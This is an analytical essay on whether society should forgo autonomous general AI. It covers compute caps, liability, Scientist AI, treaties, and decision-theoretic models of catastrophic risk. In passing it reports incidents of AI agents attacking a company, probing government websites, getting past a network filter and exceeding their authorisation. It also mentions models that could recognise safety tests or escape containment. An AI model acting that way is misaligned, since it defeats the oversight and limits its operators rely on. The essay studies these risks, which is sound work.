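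### Giving up a combination

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposed forgoing only systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, thinks the most acute danger comes from the combination. He would therefore keep self-driving cars, highly intelligent programs that only answer questions, and personal assistants of modest intelligence, and apply stricter rules to systems that come close to having all three properties.

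Aguirre treats superintelligence more severely than human-level AGI, much as Perrow sorted technologies into those to abandon, restrict or tolerate. He would prohibit superintelligence by limiting computing power. Training the most capable models takes an enormous number of specialised chips. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch these chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of them. Governments could therefore cap the computation that goes into a model and the speed at which it runs, and have the chips enforce both caps. A chip might stop working unless it regularly received a new licence, or connect only to chips on an approved list. Its response time could also show roughly where it is. If it answers a signed message within two thousandths of a second, it must be within 300 kilometres of the sender, because no signal travels faster than light.

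Aguirre admits that such caps could stop working. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system that needs 100 times the permitted computation today would need about the permitted amount in five years. Governments would have to find something else to regulate or keep lowering the cap, which would affect more and more ordinary computers.

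A cap would not prevent human-level AGI unless it were quite low, so here Aguirre relies more on liability and regulation. Developers of a system with all three properties would be strictly liable, so they would have to pay for any harm it did even if they had been careful. In some cases individuals could face criminal charges. Developers who could show that a system lacked one of the properties, or that they could keep that property manageable, would have to pay only for harm that was their fault. Aguirre hopes companies would then decide not to build full AGI until they could control it.

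Liability works best on a company that expects to survive and pay damages. It is a weak deterrent when a catastrophe would leave no court to hear the claim, or when a start-up would go bankrupt long before it had paid the damages. Aguirre would also let judges order a company to stop before harm occurs, which solves part of the problem if the judges can recognise the danger in time.

*Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, calls the permitted systems "Tool AI". People would make the important decisions, and any autonomous part would need guaranteed limits on what it can do. A "guarantee" here means a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as in aviation safety. A system could therefore fail the test in premise 1, which demands a proof, and still pass Aguirre's.

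### A line at new code

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, drew the line by autonomy alone. They worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked the following year. A shop's complaints system illustrates their five levels:

| Level | What the AI model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Summarises a complaint for a clerk |
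| Router | Which fixed path the program takes | Sends the complaint to refunds or repairs |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | Looks up the customer's order |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | Investigates, pays a refund and writes to the customer |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including new code | Writes and runs a new refund program |

Mitchell and colleagues would forgo only the last level. At the other four, developers decide what code the system can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting strangers. A system at the last level writes its own code, so it might find a way nobody foresaw to contact them.

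To compare risks and benefits, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from research, industry surveys, product marketing and the news, then sorted them under values such as safety, privacy and efficiency. They did not measure how much harm or good the agents did. They concluded that risks to people grow with autonomy and that fully autonomous agents have "no clear benefit". The second conclusion goes further than their analysis, which also found that agents could become more helpful and efficient as their autonomy increased.

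They also define the last level, full autonomy, in two ways. Their table includes any model that creates and runs new code, but elsewhere they describe full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding assistant that writes and tests programs on a computer with no outside connection is fully autonomous by the first definition but not by the second. The second is more sensible, because new code is dangerous mainly when it can reach something important. But a ban based on it would allow any agent whose constraints hold, so the ban would still depend on containment.

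### Intelligence without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would build intelligent AI without any agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argued that an AI system must have intelligence, goals, and ways to affect the world to be a dangerous agent, and that each of these is a matter of degree. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and it would only estimate probabilities and explain them. If a chemist asked whether a new drug would damage the liver, the system would weigh the possible explanations of the evidence and might answer that the probability is 12%.

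Ordinary language models learn to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation in the process. Developers then reward answers that people like, which can teach a model to flatter or deceive. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to avoid both problems with a system called the Predictor. If a company's brochure says that a bridge is safe, the training data would record that the company claimed this. The Predictor then has to explain the claim, which the company may have made because the bridge is safe or because it wants customers. Training also never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people act on its answers, so it has no direct incentive to learn to influence events.

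Their safety argument has four steps:

1. Training scores the Predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of data.
2. To cause serious harm despite a guardrail, it would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions.
3. Very few of the possible Predictors do this, and training has no direct reason to favour them.
4. So training is unlikely to produce a dangerous one.

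Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on this probability, but it depends on assumptions about how training behaves and how rare dangerous Predictors are. A neural network can change many answers at once through a single learned feature, so coordinated errors may be less rare than they seem. The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or errors caused by too little data or computing power. It requires a procedure for labelling claims, but the paper only lists the requirements such a procedure must meet.

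The Predictor could also supervise an agent. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), separate software plans a task and proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates the consequences, and another layer allows the installation only if the risks are below set thresholds. Bengio and colleagues use a similar test for answers, comparing the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it doesn't. Suppose the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 if it doesn't answer and 1 in 1,000 if it does. Answering raises the odds about tenfold, so even a system with a lenient limit of fivefold would refuse.

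If a Scientist AI works, society could forgo autonomous general AI and still have a general, very intelligent adviser. That would make it much harder to defend the argument's unstated fifth premise, that forgoing autonomous general AI would be a large loss.

### How tools become agents

A user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent with a simple loop. A program would ask it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025 and suggested that another copy of the Scientist AI check each question and answer. The copy would have to be at least as capable as the system it checks. That should help while the developer controls both copies, but someone who stole the model could run it without the check. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures are not enough and that laws and treaties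 are needed too.

*Tools want to become agents* describes how this could happen without a malicious user. Suppose a company asks a tool for the best plan to cut its delivery costs. The tool may be the company's most powerful resource, so the best plan may be to put it in charge of deliveries. The company can reject that plan if it is stated openly, but might not notice if the plan included installing a complicated program that would act as an agent. This worry applies less to a system that only estimates the results of plans people have written, because it doesn't choose the plan.

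Companies may also turn tools into agents because agents are worth more. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems that act and learn from the results will be more intelligent, efficient and valuable than systems that only advise people. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that training for effectiveness tends to make systems more agent-like, whether or not their developers intend it. If both are right, voluntary restrictions will not last. Aguirre's liability rules are meant to change this incentive by making full AGI more expensive to sell than a tool.

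### What restricted systems would lose

Under those rules, we would still lose the benefits that only agents can provide. Keep The Future Human claims that "we may lose surprisingly little", because the world already has millions of scientists who could do much more with better tools. The chapter concedes that cures for diseases would take longer, and calls this "a real cost". Bengio and colleagues think a Scientist AI could replace agents in much research, since a system that estimates probabilities can identify which experiment would best distinguish between two theories. People or simpler machines would then carry out the experiment.

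The loss also depends on how often people have to intervene. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps a day and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one. The approvals take more than eight hours, so every agent needs a full-time supervisor. If only 20 of the steps could do serious harm, approving just those takes ten minutes. This keeps nearly all the benefit, but it requires a reliable way to identify the 20 steps.

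Critics can also object that the three properties have no sharp boundaries. An assistant might at first need approval to spend any money, then only to spend more than $10, then $100, then $1,000. No single change turns it from a tool into an autonomous agent. Aguirre agrees that AGI is hard to define, and says that under any existing definition people would still disagree about whether or when it had arrived. But laws often draw lines across a continuous range. Driving at 31 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 30, yet speed limits still save lives. A somewhat arbitrary limit is enough if most of the danger lies well beyond it.

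The harder problem is that companies can design systems to stay just inside a limit. A company might connect a general adviser, a clever planner and a simple program that carries out orders. None has all three properties, but together they might. Yet Aguirre recommends building systems from separate parts, because people can monitor what passes between them. A regulator would therefore have to assess the whole system, including how much people really control it.

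### For good, until it is safe, or for six months

In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in the magazine *Wired* that society should give up some technologies in genetics, robotics and nanotechnology. This relinquishment, as he called it, included limits on pursuing some kinds of knowledge. An article from the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy reports that he cited the US government's decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that such technologies were inevitable and that responsible oversight was a better answer. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* called global relinquishment "obviously unrealistic".

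Joy's proposal had no date or condition for ending the restriction. The Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, does have conditions. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported it on October 22, and CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, from the Center for AI Safety, later counted more than 50,000 signatories. According to the text in Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, governments should prohibit the development of superintelligence and not lift the prohibition until two conditions are met:

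- There is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
- There is also "strong public buy-in".

A pause ends after a set time or when a task is finished. In March 2023, for example, an open letter from the same institute asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A signatory of the Superintelligence Statement stressed in Asia Times that it called for a global ban, not another temporary pause. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who also signed, told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the prohibition's length depends on how hard its conditions are to meet.

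A law that banned superintelligence until somebody proved it safe would be permanent if no proof is possible, even if every legislator who voted for it expected one within ten years. The Statement's condition is scientific consensus, which could rest on strong evidence without a proof, so premise 1 alone does not make its prohibition permanent. But that consensus could be wrong, and it might never form if most scientists adopted Yampolskiy's standard of 100% safety.

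The Statement also covers a different class of systems from premise 4. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The Statement could therefore cover a sufficiently capable Scientist AI, even though it has no goals, until scientists and the public accepted it. It would not cover an autonomous general system only as capable as an ordinary office worker, even if nobody could contain it.

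### One party's restraint

In the conclusion of the five-line argument, "society" must choose, as if it were one person. In practice, several companies and governments decide separately. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over a decade. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 65%. If one company stops, it falls only to about 61%, and if nine stop, it is still 10%. One company's restraint may reduce the risk further if others depend on copying its research, or raise it if customers and staff move to a less careful rival.

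Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* lists four ways a race to AGI could end. The participants could stop, either by agreement or because somebody forces them to. One could win and prevent the others from continuing. They could destroy one another's ability to race. Or they could all keep racing until several had built superintelligence. The chapter argues that no participant can stop alone, because each expects the others to rush ahead.

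Whether an agreement could work depends on what the participants want. Suppose two countries can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each gains 10 points. If both race, each gains 2. A country that races alone gains 7, and the one that held back gets nothing. If *p* is the probability that the other country holds back, then on average:

- holding back is worth 10*p*
- racing is worth 7*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 5*p* + 2

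Holding back is better when *p* is above 40%. Both countries would prefer a joint halt, but either will race if it thinks the other will probably cheat. Inspections can solve this by making each more confident that the other will halt. But if racing alone were worth 12, racing would be better for any *p*, and an agreement would also need penalties.

Aguirre argues that AGI would absorb power rather than give it to its builders, so he thinks racing alone in the example is worth much less than governments suppose. He says the United States and China must each decide for their own reasons not to build superintelligence, and then sign an agreement with strong verification. He notes that armies have chosen not to build forces of cloned soldiers, although doing so is probably possible. The world has been less successful, however, at stopping great powers from building something they badly want.

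### A treaty that one side broke

Nobody can guarantee that every government and company will obey a ban on AI. Anyone who rejects AI because its containment is not guaranteed would have to reject the ban by the same standard. Since neither option meets that standard, it is more useful to compare the risks that remain under each.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a ban can fail and still be worth having. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, without waiting for other countries. The convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons, but it did not create an inspection system.

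The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and joined it, then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1994, Matthew Meselson and colleagues mapped the victims' locations in a study in *Science* and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Farm animals had died further along the same line. By then, a senior scientist had defected to Britain in 1989 and President Yeltsin had admitted to the programme in 1992.

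The ban therefore failed to stop one of its most powerful members for about 17 years. But the United States destroyed its stockpile, more than 180 countries have joined the convention, and no government now openly claims to have biological weapons. The treaty may not be the only reason, since many generals doubted the weapons were useful. Governments also failed to correct the treaty's main weakness, its lack of inspections. Years of negotiation over them collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

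A ban on AI would in some ways be easier to enforce than the ban on biological weapons. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, whereas training the largest AI models takes huge data centres that use as much electricity as a city. This advantage will shrink if the necessary computing power keeps falling. Cheating might also be more dangerous. The Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in a war, but a secret superintelligence might escape even if its owners never meant to use it.

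Even so, an imperfect ban could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose the hazard rate is 1% a year without a ban and still 0.1% with one, because a few developers cheat. The risk over a century falls from 63% to about 10%. Defenders of AI can make the same argument for imperfect containment, which would be just as good if it lowered the hazard rate by the same amount.

### Restraint in 2026

Developers held back some of their work in 2026, mostly after their own systems had caused trouble. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, said that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) was on hold until August 28. Anthropic announced in August that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several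 weeks.

OpenAI went further in September. The Press Trust of India reported that it had paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got past a network filter. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model, which had been planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

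These decisions show that a company can hold back one model, or one kind of training, without forgoing autonomous general AI altogether. But each company decided for itself when to stop, and OpenAI made resuming conditional on its own confidence. The Superintelligence Statement would leave that judgement to scientists and the public.

Competition also led Anthropic to drop, in February, its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This makes sense if a company that stops alone achieves little. But under such a policy, no leading company would have to stop when the race is close, which is when they all have the least time to spend on safety.

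In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a way round this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Evaluators may discover dangers sooner, but they slow companies down only if somebody acts on their findings. Coordination on pace could slow companies down, though they may need their governments' permission, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

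The US government opposed a general slowdown. The Associated Press reported on September 29 that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. On the same day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Gizmodo reported that on October 4 he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

Aguirre's plan requires both the United States and China to decide against superintelligence. By early October they had agreed only to talk about it. Axios reported in September that the two governments would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November.

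## How to choose when every option is bad

If the five-line argument is right, society must pick the less bad of two failures, but the argument includes no method for telling which one that is.

### The break-even risk

Let forgoing be worth 0, a successful AI *B*, and a catastrophe −*L*. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, building is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* on average, which equals *B* − *p*(*B* + *L*). Building is therefore better than forgoing, on average, only if:

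*p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*)

If the loss is as large as the benefit, the break-even risk is 50%. The break-even risk falls to 1% if the loss is 99 times the benefit, and to about one in a million if the loss is a million times the benefit. Two people who both put the risk at 5% can therefore reach opposite decisions if one thinks a catastrophe would be far worse than the other does.

If the hazard rate is low, even a catastrophe that is certain to happen eventually may be thousands of years away, and people would enjoy the benefits in the meantime. Setting *p* to 1 because catastrophe is certain ignores this delay and always makes building look worse. Whether building is the better choice depends on how many years of benefit would make up for the loss.

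Forgoing AI also carries risk, since a pandemic or a nuclear war might cause the same catastrophe. Suppose the probability of this is *q* without AI, and a successful AI would reduce it to zero. The break-even risk then rises to (*B* + *qL*)/(*B* + *L*). If *q* is 1% and the loss is a million times the benefit, the break-even risk is about 1% instead of one in a million. When the loss is that large, the choice depends almost entirely on which option is less likely to end in catastrophe.

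### Waiting as a third option

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose a successful AI adds 100 points and a catastrophe subtracts 9,900, so the break-even risk is 1%. Suppose also that the risk today is 2%, each year of waiting subtracts 3 points, and ten years of research would lower the risk to 0.5%.

| Option | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 − 2% × 10,000 | −100 |
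| Forgo | | 0 |
| Wait ten years, then build | 100 − 0.5% × 10,000 − 10 × 3 | 20 |

Waiting is better than building now if the fall in risk, multiplied by *B* + *L*, is greater than the value lost by waiting. It is better than forgoing if *B* is greater than the value lost by waiting plus the remaining risk multiplied by *B* + *L*. In the example, if ten years of research lowered the risk only to 0.8%, waiting would be worth −10 points, which is better than building now but worse than forgoing.

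How long to wait depends on how quickly the risk falls. In this example, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk by more than 0.03 percentage points. If the risk falls by 13% each year, to about 0.5% after ten years, people should wait 16 years and then build. By then the risk is 0.22% and the plan is worth about 30 points.

Waiting also lets people forgo AI later if the research disappoints them. They lose this option if a rival builds the system in the meantime.

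### Maximin and precaution

These calculations use expected value, the average of possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Expected value suits an insurer, which knows roughly how common each kind of accident is, covers thousands of them and can survive a bad year. Extinction happens at most once, there are no past cases to learn from, and nobody survives to make up the loss. If the loss is a million times the benefit, the decision may depend on whether the risk is one in 500,000 or one in two million, and nobody can estimate the risk from AI that precisely.

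The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which requires no probabilities. If forgoing AI is always worth 0, maximin favors forgoing it even if the risk of catastrophe from AI is one in a trillion. But if people might also go extinct without AI, both options have the same worst outcome and maximin ranks them equally.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, argued in 2006 that maximin is a reasonable form of precaution when three conditions hold:

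- People have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have outcomes they cannot accept.

The philosopher Hopster notes that Gardiner also restricts the rule to "realistic outcomes", so that people need not guard against every imaginable disaster.

Autonomous general AI probably meets the first condition and certainly meets the third, if the five-line argument is right. The second is doubtful because a healthy person with a good income may care little about what AI could add, while someone with a fatal disease may care a great deal. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether extinction is a realistic outcome.

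The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. He still supported a narrower rule against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided regulators also consider the costs of the precautions and any new risks they create. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, report growing support for principles limited to catastrophes, although many people doubt that one consistent principle could cover every kind of risk. *There is no core to precaution* rejects even Gardiner's version of the principle and uses several practices from navigation to illustrate its argument that no single rule can capture precaution.

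Neil Manson objects that precautions might themselves lead to catastrophe. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* compares the reasoning he attacks to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God in case unbelievers suffer for ever. For all anyone knows, God might instead punish those who believe only to be on the safe side. Similarly, a ban on AI might prevent a discovery that would have stopped a pandemic. This possibility alone isn't enough to reject a ban, but it shows that anyone who relies on precaution has to judge which catastrophes are more plausible, which is already a rough judgement of probability.

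Expected value is the better guide when reasonable estimates of the risk are all above or all below the break-even level. Maximin is more attractive when the estimates fall on both sides of it, the benefits are modest, and the cautious option really is safe.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses standard economic models to compare the benefits of AI with the risk of extinction. In the simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

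He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of losing that year is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption. Using AI for another year raises consumption by 10%, so it is worth starting. At a 2% risk, the expected loss would be 12%, so it would be better not to start.

As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. At a 1% annual risk of extinction, they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare (log utility), people should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, with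 a "risk aversion" of 2 in Jones's terms, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a total risk of 4%.

In his second model, people run the risk only once, when they adopt AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
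| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The acceptable risk is only 7.1%, even in exchange for unlimited wealth, because welfare has an upper limit. With a risk aversion of 2, welfare is 6 units today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. If the economy would otherwise stand still, people should therefore accept a risk of at most one in seven, or about 14%, to reach that limit. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring half of the gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

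Longer lives make a much bigger difference, because extra years do not lose their value in the same way. In the last column, where AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, even cautious people should accept a risk of more than one in four.

Jones acknowledges that it may be better to delay AI until safety research has lowered the risk. Tom Houlden's forum post *The AI Dilemma* adds pauses to the model. Houlden later found an error in his code, and the corrected results favor a pause in some cases. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish decision-makers would accept a higher risk.

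### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, and objects to comparing it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

Suppose people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. Bostrom assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising the average to 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *p*, life expectancy is (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years, which exceeds 40 years if *p* is below about 97%. In the break-even formula, *B* is the 1,360 extra years and *L* is the 40 years people already expect.

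The result depends heavily on these assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%. If people value each year 3% less than the year before, the 97% figure falls to about 44%, because most of the extra years are far in the future. Bostrom also accepts that few people would toss a coin to double their remaining lifespan if tails meant immediate death.

He then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. Let *p*₀ be the risk today and *r* the rate at which it falls. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after it. The best delay in years is:

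(1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the result is negative, launching at once is best. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of 9.4 years for an initial risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, and about eight months for an initial risk of 20%. The delay is shorter when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

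Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore recommends reaching that point quickly and being ready to pause, often for months or a few years. The length of the pause should depend on safety tests. In his model, a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time. But a system that recognised the tests might pass every one and still be dangerous, so the model may overstate the value of testing.

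He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early, move the work to armies or less careful developers, or become permanent. Faster chips and better algorithms might also accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden, more dangerous jump when it ended. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Future generations and consent

Bostrom says his calculation counts only people alive now. If future generations count equally, a delay loses a much smaller share of what is at stake. Suppose humanity could last another million years. A century's delay uses up one ten-thousandth of that time, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.01 percentage points. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best on this view.

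In Jones's model, the acceptable risk depends on whether AI extends people's lives. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the future counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, partly because Jones assumes a constant birth rate, so longer lives also mean more people. That rise in population is worth a large risk only to someone who ranks populations by total welfare, the theory that leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

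Giving future generations full weight also has a drawback. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley point out that it would require people alive today to make extreme sacrifices for small reductions in risk, which democratic governments cannot ask of them. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. In most of the cases he models, it is worth spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce the risk from AI, even if future generations count for nothing.

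A second objection concerns consent. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Anyone sensible would refuse. The break-even formula gives the same answer, since saving five minutes is worth risking 40 years of life only if the chance of death is below about one in four million. The example is a good argument against taking a risk for a small benefit, but Bostrom thinks the benefit of superintelligence is enormous.

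In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström argues that a patient can refuse surgery, but nobody can opt out when a company launches a superintelligence. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000, and that many care about future generations as well as their own lifespans. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

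A majority vote seems a fair minimum for a decision that could kill everyone, although it would still impose the risk on those who voted no. Forgoing AI also affects people who have not agreed to it. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch than young, healthy and comfortable people. A vote would at least include all of them, whereas now a few companies decide.

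Bostrom's method of averaging lifespans has a related problem. It would favour certain death for 96% of people if the other 4% could then live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 56 years instead of 40. Almost nobody would accept that, so average life expectancy is a poor guide unless it is combined with a rule about fairness or consent. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the paper assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the paper analyses only one part of a more complicated view.

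### A climb to Armageddon

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne, argues that safety measures could make matters worse, whereas the arguments so far all assume that they help. In its analogy, a climber is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would not prevent the fall, but it would help her climb high enough for the fall to kill her. Refusing is kindest, because she would then break only a few bones.

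The argument about AI has the same structure:

1. A safety failure is certain, where a failure means an event that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

The argument concludes that people should not provide safety measures. The philosophers present it as a puzzle and ask readers to decide which premise to reject. They do not apply it to measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, which do not make the instruments more dangerous.

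They consider three responses. Optimists reject the first premise, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. The philosophers answer that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that it takes more precision than causing damage does. They add that even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes get ahead. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger. The later Luthor gets the upper hand, the more harm he can do. But catastrophe is not certain if the yearly risk falls fast enough, and they do not show that it cannot fall that fast.

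Mitigators hope to limit the damage from a failure, as a net would for the climber. The reply is that repairing damage is usually harder than causing it, and that mitigation may delay the failure until AI is more powerful. But Cappelen and colleagues accept that some measures both prevent failures and limit their damage. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, would let the climber go higher and give her something to grab if she fell. If enough safety measures are like handles, the second premise is false.

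Holists consider more than the first failure, because people may learn from it or AI may do enough good to outweigh it. The philosophers describe a terrorist who plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city. If the police can save only the village, they should do so, even though the first attack will then be the larger one on the town. The paper describes holists as rejecting the third premise, but this example grants the third premise and contradicts the second, because saving the village makes the first disaster worse but the overall outcome better.

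The same problem affects the argument about AI. Suppose that without safety measures the first failure would kill 10,000 people. If development then continued, a later failure would kill a million. With safety measures, only the later failure would happen. Let *k* be the chance that the early failure makes people stop for good, and *s* the chance that safety measures prevent the later one. The expected deaths are:

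- without safety measures: 10,000 + (1 − *k*) × 1,000,000
- with safety measures: (1 − *s*) × 1,000,000

Withholding safety measures saves lives only if *k* is more than one percentage point higher than *s*. If safety measures can't prevent the later failure, a 2% chance that the early disaster ends development is enough. If they have a 20% chance of preventing it, the early disaster must have more than a 21% chance of ending development. Past disasters suggest that the chance is not that high. A leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, but the chemical industry continued.

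Some people hope to learn from failure. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if refusing chalk is right for one climb, it is right for every climb. Their argument works for a climber, who starts again from the ground after each fall. But AI developers would keep their chips, models and knowledge after a failure, so they would start the next climb from almost the same height.

Whether the third premise holds also depends on the safety measure. Training that makes a chatbot reliable enough to sell may help fund more powerful systems. But a cap on computing power, or a test that stops a dangerous model from being released, keeps AI less powerful than it would have been. If building ever more powerful AI really does make catastrophe certain, the best response is to stop, so the argument is a better reason to forgo powerful AI than to build it without safety measures.

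### If control might be impossible

Most people who take the five-line argument seriously are unsure whether it is right. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that control is impossible, in which case building AI would certainly end in catastrophe, and that the risk is 0.5% if control is possible. The total risk is 30% + 70% × 0.5%, or about 30.4%. With a benefit of 100 points and a loss of 9,900, the break-even risk is 1%, so forgoing AI is much better. If the loss were only as large as the benefit, the break-even risk would be 50% and building AI would be better.

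The result also depends on assuming that impossibility makes catastrophe certain. If impossibility meant only a 10% risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 3.4%, still above the break-even risk of 1%. If it meant a 1% risk, the total would be 0.65%, and building would be worthwhile.

Research could help by finding out whether control is possible. Suppose catastrophe is certain if it isn't, and people will forgo AI unless they learn more. A study that always gave the right answer would have a 70% chance of finding that control is possible. People could then build AI worth 50 points on average, after allowing for the remaining risk. The study is therefore worth 35 points. A less reliable study is worth much less:

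| How often the study is right | Chance that control is impossible after a favourable result | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.43% | 5 |
| 99.5% | 0.21% | 20 |
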